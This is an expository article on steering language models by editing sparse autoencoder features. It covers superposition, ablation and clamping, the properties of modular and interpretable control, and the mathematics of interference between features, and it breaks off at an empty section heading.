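# Feature-level interventions for modular and interpretable control of language models

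## Neurons, features and what it means to intervene on them

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Along the way it produces a very large number of intermediate values, and software can overwrite any of them while the model runs. Feature-level intervention is an attempt to change these values in a way that a person can follow. The operator works with features rather than single values. A feature is a learned direction in the space of those values, intended to represent one concept, and the operator can strengthen, weaken or remove it. The remaining layers then run on the altered values, which may change the text the model produces.

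The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. It reached production models in 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, and changed its output by editing them (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). The demonstration known as Golden Gate Claude used one of those features, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

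### The residual stream and its neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer carries one running vector for each token, the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both read the stream and add their output back to it. With normalisation steps left out, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, one layer does this to the stream h:

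h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token, whether in the stream or inside a block. Each block adds its output to the stream, so the stream at a late layer equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. A vector added at layer 10 is therefore still part of the sum at layer 20, unless a block in between cancels it. But later blocks also read the altered stream and may produce different outputs as a result. The total effect of an edit includes both the added vector and these changed outputs, and only the added vector's contribution follows from simple arithmetic.

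The MLP block is where the neurons are. In its standard form,

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own row of W₁, adds an offset, and passes the result through σ. That gives a single number. The number then multiplies the neuron's column of W₂, and the product goes into the stream. So a neuron has one value that varies from token to token and one output vector that stays fixed. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 of them by the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

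There is some reason to hope that neurons line up with concepts, because σ acts on each neuron in an MLP block separately. This makes the block's coordinates meaningful, whereas those of the residual stream are arbitrary: one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a space like the MLP's has a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. In some networks, neurons do line up with concepts. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves and apparently nothing else. If language models worked like this throughout, controlling them would mostly mean finding the right neuron and reducing its activation.

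Individual neurons often do not correspond to single concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a unit that responds to several apparently unrelated concepts polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron shifts behaviour tied to each concept. This requirement matters for control because an operator who silences the neuron to suppress Korean may damage citations as well. Researchers disagree about how polysemantic neurons are.

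### Superposition, and three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons combines two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The dot product of the activation with that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of the direction strengthens it. In the strong form of the hypothesis, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, there are more of these directions than dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal.

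A small case shows what this does to neurons. Take two neurons and three concepts, A, B and C, stored as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.50, 0.87)

C = (−0.50, −0.87)

Each pair gives the values of neuron 1 and neuron 2, in that order. (Negative values are impossible for a ReLU neuron but possible in the gated MLP blocks of newer models such as Llama 3.) Neuron 1 is polysemantic because A raises its value and B and C each lower it. A later layer can detect which concept is present by taking the dot product of the activation with each of the three directions. If B alone is present, the readings are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. A ReLU then sets the negative readings to zero, leaving only the reading for B.

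Suppose an operator wants to suppress A. Neuron 1 looks like the right target because A lies exactly along its axis. The table gives the readings before and after the operator sets neuron 1 to zero.

| Concepts present | Activation before | Readings for A, B, C | Activation after | Readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.50, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | (0, 0.87) | 0, 0.75, −0.75 |
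| C | (−0.50, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | (0, −0.87) | 0, −0.75, 0.75 |
| A and B | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0, 0.87) | 0, 0.75, −0.75 |

The edit erases A, as intended. It also lowers the reading for B by a quarter when B is present alone, and does the same to C. In the last row, where A and B are present together, the same edit raises the reading for B from 0.5 to 0.75. This makes the edit's effect harder to predict, because whether it weakens or strengthens B depends on what else is in the text.

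Suppose instead that the operator knows the three directions and that A and B are each present at strength 1. Subtracting A's direction from (0.50, 0.87) leaves (−0.50, 0.87), which is exactly B. Editing features is attractive because it can remove A and leave only B in this way, but the three directions still overlap, so the edit also changes the readings for B and C.

Overlap lets a network store more concepts than it has dimensions, and it causes interference only when several concepts are present at once. The rarer the concepts, the more of them the network can store. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small ReLU networks to represent five artificial concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each concept absent four times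 out of five), it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The triangle above is also vulnerable to interference. If A, B and C are all present at equal strength, their vectors sum to (0, 0) and none of the three can be detected.

An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number that fit at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions could in principle represent a huge number of concepts as separate directions, with little overlap between any two.

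Neither hypothesis is an established fact. Barez and colleagues regard linear representation as a useful approximation. They cite as support the success of steering along single directions and of simple linear classifiers that identify concepts from activations. They also list several kinds of counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, including concepts spread over interacting subspaces. They warn against inferring too much from a direction that works. For example, adding or subtracting one direction can switch a model's refusals on or off, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms that nobody has found.

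Superposition does not fully explain polysemantic neurons, which can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on the first concept, the model can predict that concept's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on either of the first two concepts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions are packed together. This matters for control because the activation no longer distinguishes the first two concepts, so no choice of direction at that layer can separate them. In the triangle, the activation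 still contains the information about each concept, and a better choice of direction can recover it.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real model nobody hands over the directions, so researchers have to estimate them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. For an activation x, the encoder computes a value zᵢ for each feature i, and the decoder adds the features back up:

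zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The vector wᵢ determines when the feature is active. The vector dᵢ, its decoder direction, is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. The terms bᵢ and b₀ are learned offsets. Structurally this is close to an MLP block, and a feature resembles a neuron with one varying value and one fixed output vector. The difference is that an SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions, and that training pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues minimised

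‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, blocks a cheap trick in which the network makes every zᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

Researchers want only a small number of features to be active, but counting active features directly gives no gradient for training, so they penalize the size of zᵢ instead. This penalty also lowers the values of features that are clearly present, a bias known as shrinkage. Shrinkage is a problem for interventions because if zᵢ is a fifth too low, subtracting zᵢdᵢ leaves a fifth of the feature behind. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a feature's value only if it exceeds a threshold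 learned for that feature. A Top-k SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. For instance, *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) used a Top-k SAE with 20 active features out of 65,536.

Whatever the rule, the reconstruction is imperfect. The part that the SAE fails to reproduce is the reconstruction residual:

e = x − x̂

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term e. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

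Researchers hope that the features will be disentangled. In older machine-learning work, this word describes a set of axes that isolates the factors of variation in some data, usually with no more factors than dimensions. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions cannot be a set of independent axes. Control requires that each feature responds to one concept, and that changing its value changes the behaviour tied to that concept and little else. Meeting the first requirement does not guarantee the second, since, as Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature could respond consistently to something yet have no function in the model.

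The training loss contains no term for either property. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, so whether the resulting features are disentangled has to be tested. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in training without using a feature's effect on the model's output, because that effect can then serve as an independent check on what the feature means.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) uses "latent" for the unit an SAE learns and "feature" for the idealised concept that the unit may or may not capture. Most of the literature uses "feature" for the unit, which makes it easy to forget that the two can differ. In feature absorption, for example, a unit that seems to detect words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific unit for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Removing the "starts with S" unit then has no effect on that word. Dictionaries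 also vary with the random seed used in training. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the units recur from one seed to the next, although broad clusters of meaning are steadier. It therefore seems unlikely that an SAE simply lists the model's true concepts, but its units can still be useful for interventions.

### Adding, removing and setting a feature

By the definition of e, the activation equals the features' contributions plus the residual, with nothing missing:

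x = b₀ + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e

Three basic edits follow. The operator can add a multiple α of a feature's decoder direction, remove the feature's contribution, or set the feature to a chosen value c:

Adding: x′ = x + αdᵢ

Removing: x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

Setting: x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Papers usually call removing a feature "ablation" and setting its activation to a value c "clamping". Ablation is clamping with c = 0. Ablating a group of features means subtracting all of their contributions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this, then continues the forward pass from the altered stream.

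These edits differ in how their effects vary from token to token. Suppose a feature has the value 0 on one token, 2 on the next and 8 on a third. Adding with α = 3 shifts the activation by the same amount on every token. Removal does nothing on the first token and subtracts 2 and 8 units of dᵢ on the others. Setting the feature to 5 raises it by 5 on the first token and 3 on the second, but lowers it by 3 on the third. Clamping a feature to strengthen a concept can therefore weaken it where it was strongest. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition for this reason. Another remedy is to clamp only where the feature's value is below the target, but *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, reports that this has no significant effect on steering performance.

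The setting formula contains no e, which can make the residual look irrelevant. It drops out because the edit leaves it in place. The procedure that Templeton and colleagues describe makes this explicit: they split the activation into x̂ and e, change one feature's value inside x̂, add the untouched e back, and run the later layers on the sum. The alternative is to decode the edited features and let the result replace the activation. That gives

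x″ = x̂ + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ = x′ − e

This intervention makes the intended change but also removes everything that the SAE failed to capture. It therefore alters the model even when c is set to the current zᵢ, which leaves the feature unchanged.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines splice cost as the increase in the model's prediction loss when a reconstruction replaces the original activation. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), inserting a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 this way raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The increase is smaller in some settings. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs designed for editing several layers together, and using their reconstructions at four layers of the small model Pythia-1.4B raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398. Such increases could still easily obscure the effect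 of changing one feature, so most experiments keep the residual.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) instead decodes the edited features without restoring e, so its results reflect the method's error as well as the intervention. This is defensible for scoring an SAE as a complete description of the activation, but harsh for scoring a single edit, because incoherent text may come from omitting e and have little to do with the feature.

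Keeping the residual also has a drawback, because any information about the target concept in e survives the edit. This would hardly matter if e were random noise, but the experiments in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) indicate that it is not, since a substantial part of the error can be predicted from the activation itself. If removing a feature leaves the behaviour unchanged, the feature may therefore have been irrelevant, or the model may have used information the SAE missed. When SAEs sit at several layers, there is also a choice about whether to freeze the residuals. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes each residual on the unedited input and freezes it, which guarantees that the model behaves normally until someone makes an edit. After an edit, the frozen residuals at later layers do not respond to it, although they would in the original model.

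Papers also measure the strength of an intervention on different scales. Templeton and colleagues measured c in multiples of the largest value that the feature reached on their training text, and typically tried values between −10 and 10. They usually had to go outside the feature's natural range to get interesting results. They suspected that this was because they changed one feature at a time, when in ordinary text several related features would be active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. Duan adds one unit of the decoder direction at the last token only, whereas Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature at every token. Bhalla and colleagues set the feature to a multiple of the value of the strongest feature at that point. A steering strength of 2 therefore means different things in different papers. A fair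 comparison needs something like the measure that Bhalla and colleagues use, which is the normalised distance between the original and edited activations.

### Other ways to change what a model does

Prompting and fine-tuning are simpler alternatives to feature edits. Prompting changes the model's input text without intervening on its computation. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights and so affects every later use.

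The closest rival is the difference-in-means vector. The operator collects examples with and without a concept, records the activations at one layer, subtracts one average from the other, and adds a multiple of the result during generation:

v = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

x′ = x + αv

Adding a direction derived from examples of a concept uses the same arithmetic as adding an SAE's decoder direction. But the operator has to choose the concept and gather the examples beforehand, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without labels and its features have to be interpreted afterwards.

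## The argument for features, and what modular and interpretable control would buy

Since SAE features and difference-in-means vectors steer a model by the same arithmetic, any advantage of features must come from how well they match the concepts behind a model's behaviour. The argument that they do has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's behaviour depends on concepts that it represents in its activations.
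2. Neurons mix these concepts.
3. Learned features separate them.
4. Changing a separated concept changes the behaviour tied to it and little else.
5. So editing features gives modular and interpretable control.

All four premises are empirical, and each could hold for one model, layer or concept and fail for another. For example, polysemantic neurons are easy to find, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the common belief that networks can't be understood neuron by neuron. If a few neurons account for a behaviour, there is less to gain from using features.

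It is also unclear whether features separate concepts. Miller and colleagues cite work in which a second autoencoder rebuilt an SAE's features from a smaller set, which suggests that many features are compounds. A more general problem is that quite different dictionaries can reach a similar training loss, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. One dictionary might have separate units for speech and music while another blends the two. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. An SAE could therefore isolate a concept perfectly and still leave the operator with a unit that nobody can label.

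Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion. They concern one change at a time, so they don't show what happens when an operator makes ten. They also don't imply that anyone could have predicted the effect of a change.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that a good description of a system has parts one can change separately is older than SAEs. Miller and colleagues trace their version to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which they credit to Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf (2010). Each variable in a system comes from its own mechanism, which takes the variable's direct causes as input. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per mechanism:

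P(X₁, …, Xₘ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | Paᵢ)

where Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ. According to the principle, changing one factor neither alters the others nor gives any information about them. Air gets colder with altitude, for instance. Moving a town up a mountain would lower its temperature, but the physical relation between altitude and temperature would stay as it was.

If we strengthen a language model's feature for Paris, the principle allows the model to become more likely to mention France, but the edit should not change how unrelated features affect the output. However, the principle describes the processes that generate data, and ordinary training does not force a network's features to follow it. When Miller and colleagues trained an SAE without a penalty on overlap, its features did not move towards right angles, so they added one to bring the features closer. *Formal Semantic Control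 over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) also relies on training. It shapes the space in which an autoencoder represents whole sentences so that an operator can make local changes to their meaning.

The argument reached language models through work on SAEs. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues presented features as better units of analysis than neurons. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, explained that researchers can record every neuron in a network, silence or stimulate any of them and test any input, but still not understand the network, because polysemantic neurons have no consistent relationship to its behaviour. One neuron in a vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published similar work on SAEs the same year.

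These early statements were mostly about understanding. The edits that Templeton and colleagues made to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 suggested that features could be used to control a model as well as explain it. Later that year Bhalla and colleagues argued that intervention is a fundamental goal of interpretability and that methods should be systematically tested on it. They thought the link between interpretation and intervention was tenuous in practice, and that demonstrations like Golden Gate Claude showed only that control was possible in certain cases.

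### Why a readable feature may be a poor control

Researchers usually find a feature by watching when it is active, and then use it by changing its value. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) warns that the two can come apart. Suppose that features 1 and 2 always have equal values in ordinary text, and that some behaviour y depends only on feature 2:

y = z₂

On ordinary text, y = z₁ fits the data just as well, so no amount of such text would reveal that the formula is wrong. If both features have the value 4 and the operator sets feature 1 to zero, the formula predicts that y will fall to 0, but y actually stays at 4.

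Joshi and colleagues, following Judea Pearl, sort such claims by the kind of evidence they need. An association shows that a feature is active when a model refuses. An intervention shows that changing the feature changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. A counterfactual claim, that the model would have refused a particular prompt if the feature had been more active, is stronger still. A description that predicts when a feature is active is evidence only of an association. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which Joshi and colleagues took as causal.

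*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that is readable but ineffective for control. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about real entities and invented ones, such as the country of Norlandia. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, so it could reasonably be labelled "unknown entity". Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused to answer instead of making something up, and the model gave two fewer correct answers about real entities. Galeone and colleagues trace the problem to the output stage, where a mechanism that copies the entity's name outweighs the signal that the entity is unfamiliar, so that signal has little effect on whether the model refuses.

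A single direction can also both detect and control a behavior. The same model normally puts JSON, a structured data format, inside the markers used for code blocks. Galeone and colleagues found one direction that distinguished output with these markers from output without them, and that also removed the markers on every test query. The added vector was 0.6% of the size of the activation, and none of 100 random directions had the effect. However, they built this direction from the output weights of the two competing tokens, so it was designed to affect that choice. A direction built from the average activations for the two formats was nearly perpendicular to it. The result gives little reason to expect the same from a feature that an SAE finds without labels.

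In other cases a feature has an effect, but not the expected one. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, describe a feature that is active on the names of months. Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The feature turned out to be active only on months that followed a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. A label that accurately describes when a feature is active can therefore mislead about what strengthening it does, so a feature needs a description of each. Chalnev and colleagues picked this example because it was striking, so it does not show how common the problem is.

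### Three properties of modular control and two of interpretable control

To test the argument's conclusion, one has to say what "modular" and "interpretable" mean. Let Δᵢ be the change in some measured behaviour when the operator edits feature i, compared with the unedited model on the same prompt. Control is modular if it has three properties:

- Isolation: Δᵢ is large for the intended behaviour and close to zero for the others.
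- Additivity: if Δᵢⱼ is the change from editing features i and j together, then Δᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ.
- Stability across contexts: Δᵢ keeps its sign and approximate size on new topics, in other languages and late in long conversations.

Control is interpretable if it has two more:

- Someone can state the effect in advance. A person who knows only the feature's description and the planned change predicts the result, and does better than a person without the description.
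- Someone can inspect the edit afterwards. A second person can see which features changed and by how much, and can compare the model's output with and without the edit.

Tests can show that an edit is isolated only relative to the behaviours they measure. An edit that leaves scores on grammar and arithmetic tests unchanged may still have changed the model's politeness, which would go unnoticed unless someone measured it.

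Because an SAE's decoder sums its features, two edits are guaranteed to add up at the layer where the operator makes them, but not in later layers. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) explains that later computation can make their effects reinforce or suppress each other. For example, a later neuron might compute ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where one edit raises a from 0 to 1 and the other does the same for b. Either edit alone leaves the neuron at 0, but together they raise it to 0.5.

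Whether the effects of two edits add also depends on the scale of measurement, so any claim of additivity has to specify the scale. Suppose that a model is equally likely to refuse or answer, and that each of two edits adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal (the natural logarithm of the odds). Either edit alone raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 88%, and both together raise it to 98%. The effects add exactly in log-odds, but adding the two changes in probability would predict an impossible 126%.

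Existing steering methods are often unstable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that results vary with the target concept, the prompt and the examples used to compute the steering vector. It argues that better vectors cannot remove all of this variation, because some overlap between concepts is unavoidable.

An edit can be modular without being interpretable. In one experiment, Miller and colleagues gave their modified Gemma 2 2B a word problem about Mike, who writes letters to friends. They replaced the feature for the name Mike with one whose automatically generated description concerned aquarium capacity or fish populations. The model changed Mike to Aquaman, a comic-book superhero, and still reached the right answer of 624 pages. Apart from some rewording, the edit affected only the name, so it was well isolated in this instance. But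 someone who had read the feature's description would not have predicted that the name would change to a superhero's.

*DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool whose sliders steer the style of a draft. Users generally found the labels descriptive and the adjustments predictable, but they were less sure that a slider changed only the labelled attribute. A steering direction for one attribute can also affect length, emotional tone or formatting. Thirteen of the 16 participants used a view that compared the draft before and after an adjustment. These findings rely on users' impressions, but they suggest that people can predict and inspect a slider's effects even when those effects are poorly confined to one attribute.

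### What the properties would buy, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Removing one behaviour without retraining requires isolation, so that the rest of the model keeps working, and stability, so that the removal holds on untested prompts. The simplest method is to ablate the relevant features whenever the model runs. Features can also guide a permanent change to the weights. In PISCES, a method Barez and colleagues describe, researchers first find the SAE features for an unwanted concept. They then find neurons whose output vectors activate those features, set the features to negative values in the SAE's description of each vector, and decode the result into a new output vector. Barez and colleagues report that this reduces accuracy on the unwanted concept to near chance and is more specific than competing methods, though some prompts may still elicit the remaining knowledge.

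Prompting takes far less effort than intervening on a model's internals. A developer can add "do not discuss this topic" in seconds, and a user of a closed model can do the same without access to its activations. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often outperforms internal methods. But models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, and attackers find ways around those instructions.

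Chalnev and colleagues note that fine-tuning can be more robust than prompting, but it needs a curated dataset. It may also hide a behaviour without removing it, and later training on an unrelated task can bring the behaviour back. The best result for lasting removal that Barez and colleagues discuss came from filtering material on biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. An edit made at run time cannot offer this protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can leave the edit out.

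Additivity would make it practical to combine edits. With 20 possible edits, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. If the effects add, a developer can measure the 20 edits separately and calculate the effect of any combination. Without additivity, each combination may need its own test. The effects of prompts can't be added this way, because two instructions can conflict or change each other's meaning.

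Fine-tuned changes combine better than one might expect. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that task vectors, which are a model's fine-tuned weights minus its original weights, combine linearly. They also cite evidence that edits to a model's stored facts do not, and they consider it an open question when steering vectors do. With all three approaches, the operator can easily reverse a change by switching off the feature edit, deleting the sentence from the prompt or restoring the saved weights.

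If developers can inspect edits, they can keep a readable record of them. An entry might give the layer, a description of the feature, and the feature's value before and after the edit. Some researchers have built such records, but an entry is only as informative as its description of the feature. A prompt is easier to read because it is already in plain language, but it records only the request, not what changed inside the model. After fine-tuning, people can read the training dataset but not the millions of altered weights.

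The most ambitious benefit is predicting failures before release. A developer who could state an edit's effect in advance, and knew that it was stable, could work out where the edit would fail before users found out. This would help because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a steering vector that stops working produces no error message. Developers who use prompting or fine-tuning have to rely mainly on behavioural tests, which can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

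Prompting also has the advantage of keeping a model in internal states that text can produce. Steering can push a model into states that no prompt reaches, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), so tests of the unsteered model may be a poor guide to how the steered one behaves. This also limits the use of steering to find weaknesses, because a failure that a developer produces by steering may be one that no user could trigger with a prompt.

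### Whether control requires understanding

People control many things without knowing how they work inside, and may be able to do the same with language models. Prompting, fine-tuning and difference-in-means vectors all change behaviour without requiring anyone to explain the model's internal units. The experiments on invented entities illustrate this objection. The readable SAE feature did not increase refusals, but a direction that Galeone and colleagues chose partly for its effect did. They rotated a direction that detects invented entities by 15 degrees towards one that promotes refusal, which raised the refusal rate on plausible-sounding invented entities from 13% to 60%.

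Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) defend a general version of this view, which Joshi and colleagues discuss. Nanda and colleagues propose judging methods by their results on measurable tasks, chosen so that success would mean progress towards the real goal. Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would need to understand a model's mechanisms if its safety could be guaranteed in some other way. They report no consensus in the field, but expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

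Joshi and colleagues reply that an intervention's success on a chosen task is evidence of how it will perform in new situations only if that success rules out explanations under which it would fail elsewhere. For example, an edited model may return to an old fact when someone rephrases the question, and a steering vector may be badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. Knowing why an edit works helps a developer anticipate such failures.

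This is a good reason to want understanding, but not a reason to prefer SAE features. By Joshi and colleagues' standard, a direction that steers a model successfully is only a means of changing its behaviour. Any such direction, including an SAE decoder direction, may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut.

How much understanding an operator needs probably depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of related concepts, whereas editing knowledge requires the individual elements. A developer who wants more polite answers can use an opaque vector and test the results. A developer who has to remove a single piece of knowledge, or explain to an auditor what an edit changed, benefits more from a unit with a known meaning. Opaque vectors could in principle also be isolated, additive and stable, so features are worth the extra effort only if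 they have these properties to a greater degree or if the operator needs the explanation itself.

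## Mathematical results on when one feature can be changed alone

Isolation has the most developed mathematics of the three properties of modular control. Most of it concerns how much changing one feature disturbs the others when a model has more features than dimensions.

### Overlap and interference

Take again the three concepts stored as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, each read by a dot product with its own direction. If an operator adds an amount δ of A, the reading for concept k changes by

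dₖ · (x + δd_A) − dₖ · x = δ(dₖ · d_A)

The dot product of A's direction with itself is 1, and with B's or C's it is −½. Adding δ times A's direction therefore raises the reading for A by δ and lowers the readings for B and C by δ/2 each, whatever else the activation contains. With δ = 2, the reading for B falls by 1, which cancels the contribution of a B present at strength 1. The dot product of two features' directions is called their overlap, and the unwanted change it causes in a reading is called interference.

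Interference between features depends on the directions a later layer uses to read them, which can differ from the directions used to write them. Suppose a model writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. A later layer that reads "cat" with (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25) still recovers both values exactly, and editing one does not change the reading of the other. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that the written directions can even be nearly parallel, provided that each is almost perpendicular to the directions that read the other features. Overlap between an SAE's decoder directions therefore suggests that the features may interfere but does not prove it.

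Even with separate reading directions, the three features in the triangle cannot be perfectly isolated. Isolating them would require a three-by-three table of readings with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That table has rank 3, but vectors in two dimensions can only produce a table of rank at most 2. The same obstacle arises whenever features outnumber dimensions.

### A bound on the error from an edit

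Miller and colleagues bound how far interference can push a model's output from the output that an isolated edit would give. They make three assumptions:

- The activation is exactly a weighted sum of n feature directions of length 1, with values z and no reconstruction residual.
- The model reads each feature with the same direction that writes it. It therefore obtains Gz where it should obtain z, G being the table of all overlaps, with entries Gₖⱼ = dₖ · dⱼ.
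- A single linear map U turns the feature values into scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Let Y be the output probabilities that the true feature values would give after someone adds δ to feature j, and Ŷ the probabilities that the model gives after the same edit. Averaged over all n choices of j,

E‖Y − Ŷ‖² ≤ ½‖U‖² E‖(G − I)z‖² + ½‖U‖² δ²(n − 1)μ

Here I is the identity matrix, ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U can lengthen a vector, and μ is the mean squared overlap between two different features.

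The first term is the model's baseline error in reading its own features, which is present even when δ = 0. The second term comes from the edit. It grows with the square of the steering strength δ, so doubling δ quadruples it. It is also proportional to (n − 1)μ, the sum of one feature's squared overlaps with all the others. In the triangle this sum is 2 × ¼, and the second term is ¼‖U‖²δ².

In the proof, the two sets of scores differ by U(G − I)(z + δeⱼ), where eⱼ is the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The softmax at least halves any difference. Splitting the squared length of the remaining sum into a part with z and a part with δ gives the two terms.

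If K features chosen at random are active and their values are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², both terms depend on overlap in the same way and the bound becomes ½‖U‖²(n − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²). Ordinary SAE features do not satisfy this condition because their values are never negative, so their interference can add up where values of mixed sign would partly cancel. The assumption about U is even less realistic, because a dozen or more nonlinear layers follow an edit made halfway up a transformer. The average over j can also be low when a single feature has many close neighbours, although the proof gives a version of the bound for each feature separately.

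### Why overlap cannot vanish

The theorem would promise perfect isolation if μ were zero, but the Welch bound, a 1974 result from signal processing, rules this out when n features share m < n dimensions. The squared entries of G add up to the same total as its squared eigenvalues. The eigenvalues themselves add up to n, since every diagonal entry of G is 1, and at most m of them differ from zero. Their squares have the smallest total when all m are equal to n/m, and that total is n²/m. Taking away the n diagonal entries and dividing by n leaves a minimum for the average feature:

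summed squared overlap with all other features ≥ n/m − 1

For the triangle, this minimum is 3/2 − 1 = ½. The three directions have exactly this much overlap, so no other arrangement of three concepts in two dimensions has less total overlap. The same minimum applies to the squared interference when features have separate reading directions, as long as each feature's own reading is accurate.

The dictionary that Miller and colleagues used has 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. The minimum is 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27.4. Spread over the 65,535 other features, this is a typical overlap of only 0.02. An edit of size 1 would therefore barely move a typical other reading, but the squared shifts would add up to about 27 times the square of the intended change.

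Directions drawn at random would average 28.4, which is within 4% of the minimum, so a penalty on overlap can improve only slightly on random directions. But it can undo the clustering that training produces, where features for related concepts lie much closer together than random directions would.

### When interference does little harm

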